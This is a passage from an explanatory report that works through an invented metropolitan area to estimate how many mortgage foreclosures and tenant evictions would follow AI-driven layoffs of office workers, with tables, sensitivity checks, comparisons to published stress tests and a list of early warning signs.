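The federal eviction bans have ended, and the Supreme Court's ruling means that a new national one would probably need an act of Congress. Local programmes had until September 2025 to spend the last of the federal rental aid, and nothing on that scale seems to have replaced it. The remaining help depends on where a tenant lives. The Santa Clara programme uses local government and private money, and during the trial its monthly quota for medium-risk applicants could run out before the end of the month. Benfer et al. (2025) counted 23 places with a right to counsel by mid-2024. Some protections are shrinking. Washington, D.C., for example, has shortened its notice period.

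The example renter shows what each kind of help could do. Suppose the renter has no unemployment benefits and stays in the home throughout:

| | Short shock | Long shock |
|---|---|---|
| Rent owed when the new job starts | $7,200 | $14,400 |
| Monthly shortfall in the new job | $90 | $670 |
| Monthly balance with a $400 subsidy | +$310 | −$270 |

An eviction ban or a lawyer keeps the renter housed for longer but doesn't change the figures in the first two rows, unless the lawyer negotiates the debt down. A one-off payment of $2,000 would cover three months of the shortfall in the long shock. The $400 subsidy would solve the problem after the short shock, although paying off the back rent would still take almost two years.

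But this renter would not qualify for the subsidy in Abramson's model, because the new job pays over $2,000 a month. Extending the subsidy to laid-off clerks would cost much more and might push up rents at the cheap end of the market, which the model doesn't test. After the long shock, the renter would need either help until pay recovered or a home that cost about $530 a month.

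## A worked estimate for one metropolitan area

This estimate of how many households would lose their homes after a wave of layoffs uses an invented metropolitan area with 1 million households. Of these, 400,000 have a mortgage, 200,000 own outright and 400,000 rent. In one year, employers there cut 30,000 office jobs, or one in forty if the area has about 1.2 million workers. The layoffs affect 15,000 households with a mortgage, 4,000 that own outright and 11,000 that rent, with one job lost in each.

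As before, the short shock is 6 months without pay followed by pay 10 percent lower than before the job loss, and the long shock is 12 months without pay followed by pay 30 percent lower. The spillover version adds 15,000 service workers who go through the long shock. At their likely incomes, about 44 percent rent, or 6,600 workers. The estimate assumes that another 3,000 have a mortgage and that the rest own outright or live with relatives. It leaves out outright owners because they have no rent or mortgage to miss, though a few could lose their homes over unpaid property tax.

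### Owners with a mortgage

Each row of the table is the row above multiplied by the share in brackets, except the last two, which split the owners whose delinquencies are not cured. A dagger marks a share that is assumed rather than taken from a study.

| | Short | Long | Long with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose a job | 15,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| Cover runs out | 5,250 (35%†) | 10,500 (70%†) | 12,600 (70%†) |
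| Miss payments | 1,000 (19%) | 6,620 (63%) | 7,940 (63%) |
| Relief or a new job doesn't cure it | 300 (30%) | 3,310 (50%†) | 3,970 (50%†) |
| Sell the home | 200 (67%†) | 2,210 (67%†) | 2,650 (67%†) |
| Lose it to foreclosure | 100 (33%†) | 1,100 (33%†) | 1,320 (33%†) |

In the Federal Reserve's survey, 25 percent of adults in the top income band and 45 percent in the next one lacked three months of savings. The 35 percent figure is the midpoint, and it assumes that benefits and a partner's pay would stretch three months of savings across most of a six-month gap. The 70 percent figure is a guess.

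Running out of money doesn't always lead to a missed payment. Gerardi and colleagues found that 81 percent of owners who had no job, or whose spouse had none, and who had less than one mortgage payment saved were still up to date. Multiplying the remaining 19 percent by the 35 percent gives 6.7 percent of laid-off owners missing payments in the short shock. Pattison (2025), in *Landlords as Lenders of Last Resort*, estimates that losing a job raises an owner's chance of missing a payment by 6.4 percentage points. That estimate uses Census Bureau survey data from 1991 to 2014 and counts only job losses from layoffs, bankruptcies or the sale of a business. It is independent of the 6.7 percent figure and close enough to it to suggest that the 35 percent is reasonable.

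Neither figure suits the long shock, because most people in those surveys found work again fairly soon. The closest evidence is the study of the Hardest Hit Fund by Moulton, Chun and colleagues, which implies that about 63 percent of unemployed owners who got no help with the mortgage defaulted within four years. Those owners were already in enough trouble to look for aid, so 63 percent is probably too high for office workers.

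Pattison cites research in which nearly 70 percent of seriously late mortgages became current or got new terms within two years, so the short shock assumes that 30 percent do neither. The long shock assumes 50 percent, since fewer people can resume the old payment on 70 percent of their old pay. Of these owners, a third lose the home to foreclosure and the rest sell. In the short shock, one in ten late loans therefore ends in foreclosure, roughly the ratio in ICE's 2026 figures. Selling may be getting harder, though. Sen reported in October 2026 that mortgage rates were above 7 percent, pending sales were down and more sellers were cutting prices.

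At the national pace of June 2026, an area with 400,000 mortgages would have about 640 foreclosures a year without a shock. The short shock adds about a sixth of that number, which would be hard to notice, while the long shock adds more than one and a half times that number. The long shock's foreclosures would be spread over more than a year, because the average time from first missed payment to the end of a foreclosure is 22 months, according to research that Pattison cites.

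If the area has 20,000 homes on the market, the 3,310 homes that people sell or lose in the long shock would add 17 percent to the supply. If they all came up for sale at once, prices would fall by about 7 percent, based on the ratio that Mian and colleagues found for foreclosures. The sellers would also need somewhere to rent. WTOP's *If AI replaces white-collar workers* (2026) predicts this shift from owning to renting if the CitriniResearch scenario comes true.

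### Renters

| | Short | Long | Long with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose a job | 11,000 | 11,000 | 17,600 |
| Miss rent | 1,020 (9.3%) | 5,500 (50%†) | 8,800 (50%†) |
| Landlord sues | 490 (48%) | 2,640 (48%) | 4,220 (48%) |
| Court orders eviction (65% of cases) | 320 | 1,720 | 2,750 |
| Officer removes the tenant (17% of cases) | 80 | 450 | 720 |
| Enter a shelter (3.4% of court orders) | 11 | 58 | 93 |

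The 9.3 percent is Pattison's estimate of how much a job loss raises a renter's chance of missing rent. The 50 percent for the long shock is an assumption, set a little above the owners' combined 44 percent because renters have less saved. The last column uses the same shares for service workers as for office workers, which is probably too optimistic for service workers.

The other shares come from tenants who are poorer than most office workers. Humphries and colleagues counted about 1,390 court cases among about 2,900 tenants who had fallen behind, or 48 percent. The rates of court orders and removals come from Cook County, and the effect on shelter use comes from Cook County and New York together. Multiplying 48 percent by the 17 percent of cases that end in removal implies that an officer eventually removes 8 percent of the tenants who miss rent. Pattison's survey estimates put evictions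 after a job loss at 5 to 10 percent. They also show that renters who missed payments moved out at nearly the same rate as those who paid, which eases the worry that landlords push people out without going to court.

These effects would barely show in eviction counts. Landlords in an area this size would file nearly 31,000 cases a year even without the shock, at the 2025 rate in the places the Eviction Lab tracks. The long shock adds 9 percent to that and the spillover version 14 percent, about as much as a change in the local notice period might add. The shelter figures are smaller still, though they cover only adults whom a court ordered to leave.

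### Without relief, and with a 20 percent price fall

The rerun assumes that laid-off workers get no unemployment benefits and mortgage servicers offer no pauses or new terms. To approximate the loss of benefits, it adds 10.8 percentage points to the share of owners and renters who miss payments, the rise that Berkowitz and Basu found when the $600 supplement ended. For mortgages, it also divides the uncured share by 0.54, because Goodman and Zhu found that loans in forbearance were 46 percent less likely to enter foreclosure. Both figures come from the pandemic and may be somewhat too large.

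A separate rerun assumes that house prices fall by 20 percent, which isn't extreme for a city that loses its main industry. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) puts the fall at 30 percent in Houston's oil bust and 40 percent in Detroit's car collapse. After a 20 percent fall and selling costs of 6 percent, only owners who owe less than about 75 percent of today's value could sell and repay the loan. About 14 percent of borrowers nationally owe more than 80 percent, so the rerun assumes that a fifth owe too much to sell. It raises their chance of missing payments by 43 percent, the effect of negative equity in Ganong and Noel (2023).

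| | Short | Long | Long with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosures, main estimate | 100 | 1,100 | 1,320 |
| Foreclosures, no relief | 480 | 2,540 | 3,050 |
| Foreclosures, 20% price fall | 170 | 1,830 | 2,190 |
| Foreclosures, both | 800 | 4,210 | 5,060 |
| Tenant removals, main estimate | 80 | 450 | 720 |
| Tenant removals, no relief | 180 | 550 | 870 |

In the long shock, losing relief alone adds 1,440 foreclosures and the price fall alone adds 730. Together they add 3,110, because each makes the other's effect worse. Even the highest estimate, 5,060 foreclosures, is 1.3 percent of the area's mortgages, compared with 2.3 to 4.7 percent in 2008 and 2009, depending on state law.

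### The inputs that matter most

The estimate depends most on how many owners stop paying their mortgages during a long spell without work. Replacing the 63 percent assumed for the long shock with the 19 percent from Gerardi and colleagues would cut foreclosures from 1,100 to about 330. Which rate is more accurate depends on how long people stay out of work and how much their next job pays, and no one has yet observed either for office workers whose whole occupation is shrinking.

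The estimate for the short shock is less sensitive. *Unemployment, Negative Equity, and Strategic Default* (Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2013), an early draft of the same research, found that unemployment raised the chance of default by 5 to 13 percentage points. That range implies between 75 and 195 foreclosures in the short shock, so a temporary shock does little damage even at the high end.

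The other main input is how many owners are stuck when prices fall. A stuck owner is more than four times as likely to end in foreclosure as one who can sell (1.43 times as likely to miss payments, and three times as likely to lose the home after missing them). In a suburb where 40 percent of borrowers bought recently and are stuck, the price fall would raise long-shock foreclosures to about 2,550 instead of 1,830. Gerardi and colleagues suggest the effect on missed payments might be larger, since a third of unemployed owners with no savings and negative equity were behind on payments, compared with 19 percent of all unemployed owners with no savings.

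For renters, the main uncertainty is again the share who miss rent in the long shock, though the share whom landlords sue matters nearly as much. If landlords were more lenient with office workers who had good records and sued 24 percent of them, half the share assumed here, every figure after that row would halve.

### Published attempts

The closest published comparison is the RiskSpan stress test by Anderson and Kogler, in which a shock the size of 2008 raised lifetime defaults on non-standard mortgages from 3.6 to 7.4 percent. Defaults roughly doubled at every level of equity, from 0.96 to 2.24 percent among borrowers who owed 40 percent of the home's value or less, and from 5.97 to 12.62 percent among those who owed over 80 percent. The test does not estimate how many jobs AI will take.

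That rise of 3.8 percentage points compares with 1.7 percent of mortgages in the invented area, where 6,620 owners miss payments in the long shock. But the 2008 shock was bigger, with unemployment rising by about five points, equivalent to 60,000 jobs in an area of this size. Doubling the layoffs raises the share to 3.3 percent, close to RiskSpan's figure. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the loans are riskier than average and the model also includes a price fall.

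Chen takes a different route and calculates defaults from a formula. It starts with the ratio of a borrower's income to their debt payments, *r*, and a measure of how much income varies, σ. The chance of default in a year is then:

**P = Φ(−ln r ÷ σ)**

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts the borrower's distance from default into a probability. Chen's example is a prime borrower with *r* = 1.5 and σ = 0.20, whose chance of default is 2.1 percent. A permanent 20 percent pay cut lowers *r* to 1.2 and raises the chance of default to 18.1 percent. A 30 percent cut raises it to 40.3 percent.

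The estimated chance of default depends mostly on the starting ratio. An *r* of 1.5 means debt payments take two thirds of income, far more than most lenders would allow. Many American lenders have used a ceiling of about 43 percent, which makes *r* about 2.3. At that ratio, the formula gives a chance of default below 1 percent after a 30 percent pay cut. The formula leaves out savings, home equity and months with no pay, and those months cause most of the missed payments in the metro estimate.

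Chen's list of conditions for a wider crisis is more useful than the percentages. Income losses have to last, they have to hit many borrowers in the same place at once, and those borrowers have to be unable to refinance or get new loan terms. AI could cause the first two, but the third depends on interest rates and the housing market. Chen describes the paper as a stress test, not a forecast.

Moody's Analytics has assigned probabilities to its AI scenarios, but not to housing losses. *Top economist says companies are close to a 'Cortés moment' on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that its chief economist, Mark Zandi, gave a 40 percent chance to a smooth expansion led by AI, 25 percent to AI falling flat, 20 percent to a "jobs upheaval" and 15 percent to a productivity boom like that of the 1990s. *Macroeconomic Outlook* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes the firm's assumptions for each scenario.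 In the jobs upheaval, productivity jumps in 2026 and 2027, employers cut many jobs and create little new work to replace them, and AI shares stay high while other shares struggle. If AI falls flat, the stock market drops by about a quarter and a short, shallow recession follows, with little hiring afterwards.

Unemployment rises in the two bad scenarios, which together have a 45 percent chance. Their effects on housing differ a good deal, because AI money would keep supporting San Francisco home prices only in the jobs upheaval. Averaging them would therefore be a mistake. Matching the upheaval to the long shock with spillover and the flat scenario to the short shock gives an expected 290 foreclosures in the invented area, a number that neither scenario produces. The odds date from early 2026 and were for that year. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, below the 4.5 percent that Moody's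 expected on average, so the upheaval hasn't come on that schedule.

Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the Bank would war-game an AI shock because of fears about jobs, and might add it to its bank stress tests to capture a surge in household and company loan defaults. So far, Bank staff have modelled a different risk. The July edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a collapse in AI share prices, with a 45 percent fall in the US stock market over six quarters. In that scenario, British GDP fell by 2.2 percentage points, a smaller shock than those UK banks had withstood in earlier tests. The Bank left the effects on jobs to later work.

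It is not clear when that work will appear. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise and that the Bank had not yet decided. The Bank will include advanced AI in a 2027 test, but that test concerns cyberattacks and disrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes British households as resilient overall, although higher interest rates and costs have left some less able to absorb another shock. There seems to be no official estimate, in Britain or the United States, of how many mortgages would fail if AI replaced office workers.

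### Common errors

Most bad estimates go wrong in one of a few ways, and the invented area shows how much each one matters.

- Treating exposure as job loss. About a quarter of American workers are in the most exposed group. In this area that is 300,000 people, ten times the number who lose an office job.
- Applying 2008 default rates to owners who have equity. The foreclosure rates of 2008 and 2009 would give 9,200 to 18,800 foreclosures here, against 1,100 in the long shock. The rating agency KBRA found that only about 1 percent of more than 455,000 prime loans in mortgage pools issued since 2010 had defaulted. The opposite mistake is to assume that a rate from years of low unemployment would survive mass layoffs.
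- Counting eviction filings as evictions. The long shock produces 2,640 filings and 450 removals, so a headline that treated every filing as a removal would be about six times too high.
- Relying on national averages. Thirty thousand lost jobs would raise national unemployment by about 0.02 percentage points, too little to show in the published rate, while raising the local rate by about 2.5.
- Forgetting that forbearance can hide missed payments. If all 6,620 owners who stopped paying in the long shock had a pause like the pandemic one, credit records would show no new arrears at all. Adding up late loans and paused loans avoids this.
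- Borrowing a default rate from another market. Bloomberg's *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for AI* (2026) is about loans to companies, and the 13 percent says nothing about families with mortgages.

### Early signs, in order

Housing statistics lag behind layoffs, some by years. Chen expects a hiring freeze before layoffs or pay cuts, but a freeze is the hardest sign to see. Anderson and Kogler recommend watching each area's unemployment rate, the share of people in the labour force and the mix of occupations, all of which should change before mortgage arrears do. The timings below come from the example households and the studies of each step, so they could be shorter or longer in a real city.

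| Sign | Likely timing |
|---|---|
| Fewer job postings and fewer young hires in exposed office work | Before any layoffs |
| More office workers claiming unemployment benefits, or leaving the labour force | Months 0–3 |
| Larger card balances and new home-equity credit lines | Months 1–9 |
| Missed rent | Months 1–3 |
| Eviction filings | Months 3–6 |
| More homes for sale and more price cuts | Months 3–12 |
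| Mortgages 30 days late, or newly in forbearance | Months 5–10 |
| Mortgages 90 days late | Months 7–12 |
| Completed foreclosures | From about month 27 |
| National homelessness count | Up to 16 months after the January count |

No single row is reliable, since interest rates and changes in the law can move several of them. An AI-driven shock would move several signs in the same city, in roughly this order, with the largest increase among former office workers. A rise in late payments on FHA loans in places with few office jobs, such as Cape Coral, would point to some other cause.

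The most useful early figure might be the share of laid-off office workers still without a job after six months, which few places publish. It would show within a year of the first layoffs whether a city was closer to the short shock or the long one, more than a year before the foreclosures arrived.
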